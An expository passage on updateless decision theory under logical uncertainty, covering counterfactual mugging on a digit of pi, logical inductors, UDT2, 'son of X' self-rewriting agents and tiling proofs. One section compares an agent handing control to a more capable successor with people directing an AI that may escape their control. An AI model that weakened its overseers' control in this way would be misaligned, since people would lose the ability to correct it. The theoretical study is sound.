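Suppose the AI then gets a faster computer and meets Omega itself. If it calculates the digit and refuses to pay, it acts differently from the program it would have written to replace it. It is therefore not reflectively consistent, meaning that it would choose to replace its own way of deciding. To be reflectively consistent, it seems to need a "logical prior", a fixed set of early probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after it has proved some of the statements false. This looks absurd to P, because Omega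 might as well ask the AI to pay because 2 + 2 = 4, for the benefit of a world in which 2 + 2 = 5.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated differently. One imagined a safe that contains an ordinary fact and opens once you solve a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the solution. Another replied that UDT uses observations only to locate the agent within a fixed collection of possible worlds. But the agent can learn something about the collection itself from a calculation, such as whether one of the worlds is possible at all. UDT has no rule for this, and the reader tentatively answered that the agent should not pay.

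An agent that refuses to pay can also defend itself as it did with an ordinary coin, by saying that while it was ignorant it wanted its successor to pay, but that it no longer does. This defence has a bigger drawback here, because an agent that keeps thinking keeps making discoveries, even without new observations, and each discovery might be one that it would earlier have wanted to ignore.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt, made largely with the computer scientist Paul Christiano at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to build a logical prior. According to the notes, a good agent should pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit if offered a plain bet on its value. The workshop looked for a probability distribution over theories (sets of axioms) that may contain contradictions nobody has found yet.

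One idea was to build theories by adding axioms at random and rejecting an axiom only if it led to a short proof of a contradiction. This can get stuck, because sometimes both an axiom and its negation lead to such a proof. Another idea was to score each theory by the share of possible consistency checks it passes. A would then "counterfactually imply" B if the best-scoring theories containing both A and B scored as well as the best containing A. The problem is that Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, would counterfactually imply both that it is consistent and that it is not. Adding either claim to Peano arithmetic produces no contradiction, so both extensions get a perfect score.

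The idea that worked was to weight proofs by their length. Adding "the billionth digit of pi is even" to Peano arithmetic makes one theory, and adding "the billionth digit of pi is odd" makes another. One of the two is inconsistent, so it can be used to prove anything, but reaching the contradiction requires calculating the digit, which should take an extremely long proof. The method draws proofs at random, making long ones less likely, and throws out the invalid ones. Among the proofs that show what utility the agent gets if it performs an act *a*, the fraction that arrive at utility *u* serves as the probability of *u* given *a*. Short proofs, which only apply the rules of Omega's game, get most of the weight. If the agent gives the two theories equal weight, it pays.

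The same agent will also take a plain bet on the digit at even odds instead of calculating it. The notes fix this by having the agent choose a program to run rather than an answer to give, an idea from Dai. They don't specify how much weight each theory should get, so someone has to decide that "even" and "odd" should get equal weight for the billionth digit, and choose weights for every other mathematical question the agent might face.

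### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements in a formal language and improves them as it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a stock market. Each mathematical statement φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the market sets a price P_*n*(φ) at which anyone can buy or sell. A price of 50 cents means the inductor gives φ a probability of 0.5.

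Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" outputs theorems. By day *n*, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. A good reasoner should do better than wait for these proofs, much as a mathematician can be fairly sure of a conjecture long before anyone proves it.

Each day, a trader sees the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell, trying to profit from bad prices. An efficient trader has to work out its orders for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Its orders also have to vary continuously with the prices, because of statements like "my own price is below 50 cents". This statement is true when its price is below 50 cents, so traders will want to buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they will want to sell it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling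 would leave the market with no stable price, but one that changes its orders gradually will reach a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. To define exploitation, take every assignment of true and false that doesn't contradict, by simple propositional logic, what the deductive process has published by day *n*. Each such assignment, W, puts a value on everything the trader has bought and sold. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values,

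{ W(T_1 + … + T_*n*) : *n* ≥ 1, W consistent with the theorems published by day *n* },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here T_*i* is the trade made on day *i*, including the cash paid or received. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day after the theorem comes out, and it only ever risks the limited sum it spent before then. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe such a trader as having finite risk tolerance and earning unbounded profits.

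The criterion is a weaker form of an old test of rationality, that no bookmaker should be able to offer you a set of bets that you are certain to lose money on. Nobody with limited time can pass the old test, because a bookmaker who has proved one theorem that you haven't can take your money. The weaker form requires only that bookmakers whose strategies are quick to compute can't win unlimited amounts from a logical inductor.

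Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, there is a computable market that meets the logical induction criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain from trading. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader has nothing to gain.

Many guarantees about later beliefs follow. The price of every statement converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, theorems get probability 1, statements that the axioms refute get probability 0, and the prices as a whole obey the laws of probability. The inductor also learns patterns before it can check them. If some efficient method produces an endless list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof is. A logical inductor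 also comes to treat its future beliefs as more accurate than its current ones.

The guarantee that matters for Omega's game covers sequences that the inductor can't predict. Garrabrant and colleagues take a sequence of digits of pi so far apart that, presumably, no efficient method can predict them. On day *n*, the price of "the *n*th of these digits is a 7" approaches 10 cents, the right price for someone who can't calculate the digit. Likewise, "the digit is even" gets about 50 cents. Each price later goes to $1 or $0, once the inductor has had time to compute the digit. A logical inductor therefore gives the agent an early estimate that makes paying look good and a later one that makes it look bad.

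These guarantees concern the long run and put no limit on how long prices take to become good. The algorithm also uses its resources poorly and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. On any given day, only finitely many statements have a positive price in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, and the rest have a price of zero. An agent that consults its early beliefs about something that comes up much later may find none worth using.

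### Uncertainty about axioms

Even when the early prices are sensible, it isn't obvious how an agent should go back to them. A Bayesian's current beliefs are its prior conditioned on what it has observed, so it can set the observations aside and use the prior. As Garrabrant (2017) points out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a logical inductor's beliefs don't divide into a prior and observations. Its later prices come from traders that have had more time to compute, not from conditioning its earlier prices.

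Garrabrant had already tried to get around this with a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that hasn't been given any theorems. At every stage its beliefs form a proper probability distribution over infinite strings of bits, where each bit can represent whether a statement is true. If you condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, it behaves like a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. The distribution before conditioning doesn't assume which axioms hold, so it can serve as the prior to return to.

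His agent has one part that calculates mathematical facts and another that chooses a policy for responding to them. The second part works much as UDT 1.1 does, with the universal inductor's beliefs as its prior. If that prior gave the digit a 50% chance of being even, the agent would still pay after calculating that the digit was even.

A short program can print the digits of pi for ever. A program that matches pi for a trillion digits and then goes wrong usually needs extra instructions for where and how to go wrong. Universal priors favour strings that short programs can print, and each extra bit of program roughly halves a string's probability, so twenty extra bits cut it to about a millionth. Once a string has started out like pi, a powerful universal inductor therefore assigns almost all its probability to the string continuing like pi, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic.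 An agent using this inductor can predict the distant digit instead of giving even odds, and when that digit is even, it chooses a policy of refusing.

Garrabrant argues that a universal inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, not about what computations return. An agent that knows only Peano arithmetic can be unsure whether to add the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and no calculation from the axioms will settle it. A calculation does settle the digit of pi. Garrabrant concludes that being updateless about axioms is mostly a distraction from being updateless about computations. One reader defended the older research on axioms as a useful analogy, since asking about the output of a machine that can solve uncomputable problems is a little like asking about the output of a program you don't have time to run. This reader still agreed that it was time to move on from that research.

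### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

The second obstacle in Garrabrant's post doesn't involve pi at all. In each round, an agent takes either 5 or 10 points. It also knows a random bit *b*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor with much more computing power doesn't find out *b* until much later, but it knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it either value. Leaving out a constant factor, the agent's score is

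A + *b* × 100 × Q(A = 5 | *b* = 0),

where A is the number of points it takes and Q is the predictor's probability that it would take 5 if *b* were 0. So *b* = 0 corresponds to tails, when the agent can give up 5 points for nothing in return. On *b* = 1 it gets up to 100 extra points for being the kind of agent that would have made the sacrifice. If the predictor is accurate, the four possible policies score as follows.

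| Policy | Score if *b* = 0 | Score if *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 5 on 0 and 10 on 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take 10 on 0 and 5 on 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

Garrabrant's agent learns from its own record. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the score each act would bring, and takes the act with the higher estimate. It occasionally tries the other act as an experiment. Without these experiments, it could keep believing for ever that taking 10 would be a disaster. A rich trader could bet heavily on this and never lose money, because the bets are void whenever the agent takes 5.

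In rounds where *b* is 0, there is no extra reward, whatever the predictor predicted. Taking 5 scores 5 and taking 10 scores 10, so the agent learns from its record to take 10. In rounds where *b* is 1, the extra reward depends on what the agent would have done had *b* been 0, which its current action can't affect. Taking 10 again scores 5 points more than taking 5, so the agent ends up taking 10 almost every time. The predictor foresees this, so the agent averages about 10 points a round instead of 57.5.

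More experience doesn't help, because the best policy loses points in rounds where *b* is 0 and gains them in rounds where *b* is 1, so the agent never sees the loss and the gain together. If it had to act before learning *b*, it would find that taking 5 averages 55 points and taking 10 averages 10, and it would learn to take 5. The agent isn't reflectively consistent, because when it doesn't yet know *b* but knows that it will take 10 either way, it would like to bind itself to take 5.

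Garrabrant thinks situations like this come up all the time, whenever people stay silent about harmless things to protect their real secrets, and he says poker is all about this.

A Bayesian agent using UDT would get the full 57.5 points, because it would choose its policy using its prior for *b*. Garrabrant says that nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor. But his example avoids one difficulty with the digit of pi. The bits are independent of arithmetic, so the predictor can find out what the agent would have done with the other bit by giving the agent that bit.

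### What does Omega compute?

When the coin is a mathematical fact, it is hard to work out what you would do if the fact were different. In 2009, someone asked Nesov whether you would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the 10,000th digit of pi, and said that it would have rewarded you if 0 were odd. If so, they asked, how does anyone work out what you would do in that case?

The same reader then argued that the question has no objective answer even for the digit of pi, because what Omega calculates depends on how someone happened to program it. If you knew Omega's code, and the reward were large enough, you would rewrite your own code until Omega's procedure gave the answer you wanted. An agent using any decision procedure would then sometimes want to replace it, so no procedure would be reflectively consistent. Nesov answered that the digit of pi and the fact that 1 is odd differ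 in degree. What you know about the 10,000th digit comes from one procedure, which Omega can change without changing much else. Nearly everything you know depends on 1 being odd, so changing that fact would be far harder, but he thought the same idea still applied.

There is an objective answer to the different question of what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even, because Omega can run your program with that input. This works as long as you take Omega's word for it. If you check the digit yourself, you will discover that Omega is lying, and what you do then isn't what it wanted to know. Omega could also corrupt your check, which a reader of Nesov's post thought would give you a reason to pay. If you calculate that the digit is even, either it really is even, or it is odd and you are a copy that Omega has altered. You can't tell which, so you should act as if you didn't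 know the digit.

Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested a definition that needs no surgery. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because anything follows from a false statement. But one may have a much shorter proof than the other, and Omega could use that one. A critic asked why an agent should lose out just because the digit has a short proof of its own. The reply was that such a digit is a poor logical coin, because the coin should be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. When it isn't, it is unclear that the agent should pay.

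A more far-reaching doubt, from 2018, concerns a universal inductor that has run for so long, and seen so many digits of pi, that it is almost certain of the distant digit Omega uses. Omega takes $1 from agents whose policy is to pay if the digit is 0, and gives them $2 if it is 1. When the digit is 0, the inductor expects a policy of paying to lose about $1, so it chooses to refuse. When the digit is 1, it expects to gain about $2, so it chooses to pay, knowing that Omega will never ask for the money. If Omega goes by the policy the inductor chooses, and the digits are equally often 0 and 1, the inductor averages $1 a game, while an agent that always pays averages 50 cents.

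An obvious objection is that this agent is cheating, because if the digit had been different, its calculation would have come out differently too and it would have refused. But an inductor's traders may calculate pi in countless ways, including by well-known methods, by methods nobody has discovered yet, in encrypted form, and with checks that report an error if anyone has tampered with them. To deceive all of them consistently, Omega would have to keep changing mathematics until it had changed all of it.

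Suppose Omega changes only the calculations that it can recognise. The true digit is 1, and Omega wants to know what two inductors would do if it were 0. The traders that dominate the first inductor calculate pi in ways that Omega can't detect. After Omega's changes, this inductor still believes that the digit is 1 and still chooses to pay, so Omega rewards it. The second inductor relies on calculations that Omega recognises, so it comes to believe that the digit is 0, refuses to pay and gets nothing. The game seems unfair because in reality the two inductors have the same beliefs about the digit and make the same choice, and Omega treats them differently only because of how they calculate the digit.

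The 2018 argument also concerns how much an agent should try to ignore. Suppose Omega uses a random bit with the same $2 reward and $1 payment, and the agent can first look at a second bit that matches it 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. If the second bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. An agent that looks, and pays only when the second bit is 1, expects 62.5 cents. This works as long as Omega keeps the second bit fixed when it asks what the agent would have done. If Omega changes it to match, the agent does better by choosing before it looks. So the agent should use everything it knows that Omega's question leaves unchanged, and be updateless only about the rest. On this view, updatelessness is a way of influencing Omega's calculation, and the agent doesn't have to care about impossible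 worlds.

One reply was that an inductor can't predict a digit too far out to calculate efficiently, and that the logical version of the mugging was always about questions the agent can't answer in advance. This is fair, but it doesn't address the case that made the problem interesting, in which the agent has since worked out the digit.

Another reply describes a game in which Omega doesn't have to deceive anyone. At first, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about a certain digit's parity. Omega then sets a number *p* equal to its probability that the agent will pay $1 later, given that the digit is even. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If the digit is even, the agent may pay the $1. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability *p*. Because Omega makes its forecast before it can work out the parity, it never has to imagine arithmetic that it knows to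 be false.

If Omega forecasts well, an agent known to pay expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 at the early time, and an agent known to refuse expects $0. Refusing is still $1 better once the digit turns out to be even, so an agent that cares only about the actual digit can refuse as before. But it can't object that the question makes no sense, because that objection applies only when Omega already knows the digit and has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been different.

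## Choosing a program with little computation and running it with more

Omega can avoid imagining false arithmetic by making its forecast early. An agent can do something similar by choosing its policy before it has enough computation to work out the digit, and calculating the digit later.

The agent runs two computations. The first, called the selection stage, chooses a program within a tight limit on computing steps. The second, called the execution stage, is larger and runs the chosen program to produce the action. The program can calculate the digit of pi, or anything else that would have taken the selection stage too long, and act on the results. But these results can't affect which program the agent chooses, because it has already made that choice.

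Suppose the selection stage is limited to a million steps and computing the digit takes a billion. The selection stage then assigns a probability of 0.5 each to odd and even. The table shows three programs' expected earnings under these probabilities, in Omega's game and in a plain bet that pays $100 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

| Program | Omega's game | Plain bet |
|---|---|---|
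| Say yes | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Say no | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate the digit and say yes only if it is odd | $0 | +$50 |

The program in the bottom row earns nothing in Omega's game, because it would refuse to pay if the digit were even. So the agent chooses to say yes, and it pays even if it has since calculated that the digit is even. When someone offers it the plain bet, the same agent calculates first. These are the two answers the MIRI workshop wanted from a good agent.

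*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* turns this into an algorithm that uses the workshop's method of drawing random proofs to look for the program with the highest expected utility, then runs that program and returns the result. The notes call the algorithm UDT1.5 rather than giving it a whole version number, because it might turn out to be wrong.

### Dai's UDT2

The idea of choosing a program goes back to an email that Dai sent to a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He was trying to solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two agents, A and B, rather than counterfactual mugging. Whatever one agent does, the other does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Both use UDT, and both know that A must answer within 10^100 steps and B within 3^^^3.

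The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. A tower of four 3s equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, while 10^100 has 101.

B can therefore do everything A can do and still have almost all its time left. While B works out what would follow from each of its own moves, it will probably simulate A and so prove what A plays. Dai calls this "unintentional simulation". Without the proof, B could reason that A decides the way B does and would probably cooperate if B did. Once B has the proof, it treats A's move as fixed and does better by defecting. A then either cooperates while B defects, or predicts B's defection and defects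 too. B is in much the same position as an agent that has calculated the digit of pi and no longer sees a reason to pay.

Dai thinks that A should rewrite itself as a program, K, instead of picking a move. K simulates the original A and B and cooperates if both turn into K within a certain time limit. Otherwise, K defects.

Suppose B now proves that A turns into K. B still doesn't know what A will play, because K's move depends on what B does. But B can easily prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. Both cooperate if B becomes K, and otherwise the best B can get is mutual defection. So B becomes K, whether or not it simulated A first. K has to follow the original B only up to the time limit, so A has enough computation to run K if the limit is short enough.

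Two changes to UDT 1.0 produce this behaviour. The agent now chooses among programs it could become, and it considers the consequences of how long it takes to decide. Dai notes that both changes are needed anyway, because an agent that improves itself has to compare programs, and an agent with limited computing power has to watch how much it uses.

Dai had already shown in April 2010 that the time an agent takes can matter as much as its answer. In one of his variants of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates you for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulated you chooses one box within that time. You have 10^200 free steps. If you think for 10^150 steps and then take one box, you find it empty, although you gave the answer Omega rewards. In another variant, Omega spends 10^100 steps predicting which of a million boxes you will choose and puts $1 million in each of the others.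 You have only slightly more steps than Omega and can't see its program. It hardly matters which box you choose, as long as you choose it by a calculation that Omega can't predict.

UDT2 keeps the "mathematical intuition" of Dai's earlier theory, the part that estimates what would follow from the agent's choices, and lets it run continuously. Every so often the agent interrupts it and uses it to evaluate, for each program T, what would follow if the agent became T at the end of the interruption. The agent then runs the T with the highest expected utility. One of these programs amounts to running the mathematical intuition for another period and then repeating the comparison, so the agent can always decide to think longer.

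UDT2 could pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi. At the first interruption, the agent hasn't calculated the digit, so becoming a program that pays is worth $4,950. If the agent expects that with more thought it would calculate the digit and refuse to pay whenever it is even, waiting is worth nothing, because Omega doesn't reward agents that would refuse. The agent therefore switches to the paying program at once. In the plain bet, waiting is worth $50 and switching to a fixed answer is worth nothing, so the agent waits.

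Dai also thought that UDT2 would solve the problem of the two numbered copies that get $10 each for giving different answers. Each copy can become the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". It will do so if it believes that becoming this program on one input means also becoming it on the other. UDT 1.1 gets the same result by making the agent ignore its input until it has chosen a policy, but UDT2 doesn't need that rule.

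Nesov immediately replied that UDT2 is just a special case of Dai's original theory, with outputs restricted to the form "turn into program T at time *t*". A reader raised this again in 2014 in the comments on *Functional Side Effects*, a LessWrong post that Dai had found similar to UDT2, and added that one could restrict UDT 1.1 in the same way. The formulas seem to support this. But UDT2 makes the mathematical intuition's stopping time part of the choice, while the original theory doesn't specify it. Whether the agent pays in a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi depends on that stopping time.

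Dai wrote in a 2011 email that it wasn't entirely clear how to state UDT2 precisely, though he thought it was the most promising way to fix some of his theory's problems. When he reposted the email, he said he wasn't very happy with it.

### What an agent would rewrite itself into

In 2016 Garrabrant reached a similar design by asking how an agent could avoid updating on computations. Since the agent is a computation, its choice can't be independent of all computations, but it can be independent of the difficult ones if the part of the agent that chooses the policy has a strict limit on its computing power. The agent still learns facts beyond this limit, but it treats them as observations to respond to, as ordinary UDT treats the result of a coin flip.

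A policy for such facts lists what to do for each possible result of the difficult computations. Garrabrant points out that any such list is equivalent to a single program. If the list has one entry for an even digit and another for an odd one, a program can calculate the digit and return the right entry. Conversely, any program that returns an action can be written as a policy, because its output is itself the result of a computation and the policy can be "do whatever this program returns". An agent that chooses a policy for the results of computations is therefore choosing a program to run when it has more resources.

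Any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself has to make the same choice. In work on these problems, "son of X" means the agent that an agent X would turn itself into. For example, a causal agent that knows it is about to face Newcomb's predictor would rewrite itself to take one box, because the predictor hasn't examined it yet. Garrabrant argues that the logically updateless version of X is the same as son of X if the agent gains its computing power over time.

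He had two complaints about "son of" agents. The first is that they are opaque. To predict what X will do, you must work out what agent X will turn into and then what that agent will do, and you probably understand the new agent much less well than X. The second is that they lack philosophical motivation. There may be good philosophical reasons to like X, but they don't automatically carry over to son of X, and anyone who had separate reasons to like son of X would probably have given it its own name. If Garrabrant is right that the two ideas coincide, both complaints also apply to logical updatelessness.

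Christiano agreed that thinking about son of X is unsatisfying, but he didn't see why this should make X bad to build. He argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble whatever it turns into. He saw no more need to study X's successor than to study any other decision X will make.

This reply is convincing if X is equally reliable whenever it decides. But in the two-stage design, X chooses the program after very little thinking. You might trust what X decides after a day of calculation but not what it decides in the first second. Dai, who called Garrabrant's proposal the "obvious" next step for UDT, worried about how long the first computation should run.

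Garrabrant also leaves open which decision theory X should use to compare programs. He says people often assume evidential decision theory for ordinary UDT. The choice matters if Omega copied the agent's code before the selection stage ran and bases its prediction on that copy. An evidential agent then picks a program that pays and a causal agent picks one that refuses, as with a prediction based on the agent's DNA at birth.

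Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes son of X as roughly an agent with a "small" prior, a finite state of belief that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. Those computations then determine what it computes after that. Benson-Tilsen thinks such an agent is probably reflectively stable, but in a rather trivial sense. All we can say about it is that it does whatever seemed best at one point in time.

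Benson-Tilsen would prefer a "thin" prior, which an agent could compute in more and more detail without taking in any new mathematical facts. The prior would also have to include good beliefs about the consequences of different policies and let the agent use what it calculates later. He presents finding such a prior as an open problem. He allows that a small prior would also do if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from future computations and we understood it well enough. Christiano's reply doesn't give us that understanding, because he says only that we should trust the successor as much as we trust X.

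### Handing control to a more capable program

Garrabrant also gives a general reason why it is so much harder to be updateless about mathematics than about coins. In the usual models of UDT, the agent starts out knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs and learns only from observations, so it is as capable at the start as it will ever be. In effect, the initial agent makes every decision by writing a table of what to do for each observation, and its later selves just look up their instructions. For Omega's coin, the table needs only one entry, which is to pay if the coin lands tails.

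An agent that is still learning mathematics can't write such a table. A table that covers ten coin tosses needs 1,024 rows, one for each possible sequence. To fill in the rows well, the agent has to do calculations, and it didn't know their results at the start either. If it treats ten yes-or-no results as further observations, it needs 2^20 rows, or just over a million, and even more calculation to fill them in. So it chooses a complicated program instead.

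An ordinary updateless agent therefore hands control to a simple policy that it understands, while a logically updateless agent hands control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant groups this with other problems in which a limited agent directs a more capable one, including people directing an AI. The limited agent starts in control because it designs the other, but it may have trouble staying in control.

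A program and a policy can produce the same actions even if one is harder to understand than the other, so this is consistent with his argument that every program is equivalent to a policy. An agent choosing a program with little computation can foresee everything that "pay if Omega asks" will do. The program "search for a good chess move for an hour and then play it" is also equivalent to a table of positions and moves, but the agent would have to do the searches to write the table. Omega's game needs only a simple program, so paying when the game depends on a digit of pi is an easy case of delegation.

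Garrabrant thinks that, in general, an agent whose earlier and later selves never want different things must have a single centre of control throughout its existence. This centre has to be simple enough for the agent to follow at the start, and the agent must still use its power on behalf of the same centre when it is far more powerful.

### Proofs that an agent would leave itself alone

An agent that hands over control needs a reason to trust its successor. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles", like the repeating pattern on a floor, if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. UDT had always seemed like it should tile, because a UDT agent already does what it would have committed itself to do. But as far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published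 a proof.

They start from the assumption that the world is fair, in the sense that a policy's success depends only on how the agent behaves. Suppose a robot's policy is to take a soldering iron to its own circuits so that it will pay Omega tomorrow. Under another policy, it pretends to use the soldering iron and pays tomorrow anyway. An outside observer couldn't tell the difference. For any policy π, eff(π) is the policy that behaves in the same way without any self-modification. The assumption, which the paper calls Policy Fairness, is that for any two policies,

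if eff(π_1) = eff(π_2), then E(*u* | π_1) = E(*u* | π_2),

where *u* is the agent's utility.

UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. To prove this, let π_m be any policy that includes self-modification. The policy eff(π_m) has no self-modification left to remove, so eff(eff(π_m)) is the same as eff(π_m). By Policy Fairness, π_m and eff(π_m) therefore have the same expected utility. So for every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good policy that doesn't.

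Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because otherwise the world could punish agents for staying as they are. But it excludes some of the cases that led people to two-stage agents. Dai's program K cooperates only if both players turn into K in time. If B cooperates without becoming K, it behaves as it would have as K but gets a worse result, so the game isn't fair in this sense. The version of Newcomb's problem with a limit of 10^100 steps isn't fair either, because Omega rewards you for how quickly you think.

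Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin may have the same flaw. *Doubts about Updatelessness* objects that Omega seems to be rewarding or penalising the agent's "ritual of cognition" instead of what it does. In its example, the two inductors calculate pi in different ways, and Omega can detect and alter the calculations of only one. If Omega can treat them differently even when they make the same choice, Policy Fairness fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

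Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for a different reason. UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the Vingean principle, that a result about trust should allow for a successor whose actions the agent can't predict, so the agent has to base its trust on more abstract knowledge. For example, you can be confident that a strong chess program will beat you even if you don't know which moves it will play.

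UDT 1.0 fits this principle better, because it chooses one response at a time. But it can get stuck pressing red in the button game, which gives it a reason to turn itself into an agent that uses UDT 1.1. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's responses, judged separately, must be at least as good as the agent's actual response. The button game violates this, because "always green" is the better policy but a single press of green looks worse to an agent that expects to press red.

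With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose it did, after some observation *o*, and call its actual policy π*. Policy Fairness implies that eff(π*) is just as good as π*. Policy Coordination then implies that eff(π*)'s response to *o* is at least as good as the self-modification. But this response doesn't modify the agent, so the agent can't have strictly preferred to modify itself.

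Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this either. The agent trusts itself only because they have assumed, without justification, that it considers its own decisions good. They therefore prove another theorem for UDT 1.0, in which the agent reasons about how it will decide. A self-modification can now change the agent's response to only one other observation, *o*′, and can't force further self-modifications.

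1. Forcing a response to *o*′ is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it when the agent would have given that response anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. It can't be worth more than the best pair of responses to *o* and *o*′, where the response to *o* doesn't modify the agent.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the response to *o*′ to a calculation that finds the best pair, without knowing which response that will be.
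4. The response to *o*′ that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair. This is a weaker assumption about coordination.
5. The agent knows that it will use UDT 1.0 at *o*′, and so will give the response that looks best on its own. It therefore expects to do at least as well by leaving itself alone as by forcing a response.

The agent no longer needs to know what it will do at *o*′, only how it will decide. But step 3 still requires its estimate of how well the calculation will do to be at least as high as if it already knew the result. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. When a selection stage has to choose among programs it doesn't understand, most of the difficulty is in judging how well each will do.

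### Whether the proofs cover a digit of pi

None of these theorems covers logical uncertainty. The agent has one fixed set of probabilities and computes exact expected utilities from it, including expectations about its own expectations. The proofs don't cover an agent whose probabilities change because it has thought for longer. The second half of the paper discusses what a theorem about such an agent would need, but offers only conjectures.

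A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it is questionable for an agent to do whatever it would have committed to at that stage. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use its later beliefs unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of the mugging in which the coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses first. The stakes are $10 and $100.

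Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega considers what you would have done on tails after seeing the same practice tosses. You should then use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of tails is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, and rewards you with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, you should pay regardless of which tosses you saw. UDT 1.1 gives both answers because it uses the practice tosses exactly when Omega does. An agent with poor early beliefs about mathematics would benefit from treating its calculations the same way, but nobody yet knows how to make it do so.

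It is unclear what counts as an observation here, because an agent's beliefs can change when it thinks for longer, even if it sees nothing new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire state of belief as its observation, so a policy specifies an action for each possible state of belief. To compare such policies, the agent needs to know how probable each later state is. But a logical inductor assigns prices to only finitely many statements at a time, and a statement that lists all of those prices is far longer than any of those statements.

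Sam Eisenstat proposed a way around this in unpublished work, which the paper describes in an appendix. He leaves the prices of short statements almost unchanged and chooses prices for the long ones so that the inductor's changes of belief look like ordinary Bayesian updates. If the inductor learns that tomorrow's list of prices is *Q*, its price for any statement φ becomes the one in *Q*. Today's price must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices,

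P_today(φ) = Σ_*Q* P_today(tomorrow's list is *Q*) × *Q*(φ).

This lets the agent separate its earlier beliefs from what it has learned since, which an ordinary logical inductor has no way to do. But an inductor can satisfy these conditions by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any change in its prices would then be an event to which it had assigned probability zero.

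An agent using UDT also needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if it followed a given policy, including policies that only very long statements can describe. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that might help, such as that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and that an agent that believes something about every number should believe it about each particular number, however long its description. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a theorem for UDT 1.0 under logical uncertainty. Demski and Martín Soto had produced a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it wasn't very good, and it didn't lead to a theorem about trust.

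The unreviewed notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* try to extend the last theorem to agents with limited computing power. The proof uses the assumption in step 3 only once, so if the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. The notes also claim that for a certain kind of learning agent, the average error shrinks to zero. In its basic form, this argument requires that the agent's response to one observation carry no information about its response to another. Dai's numbered copies would fail that condition, because each copy's choice is good evidence about the other's. The notes propose ways to do without the condition, one of which requires the agent to keep exploring.

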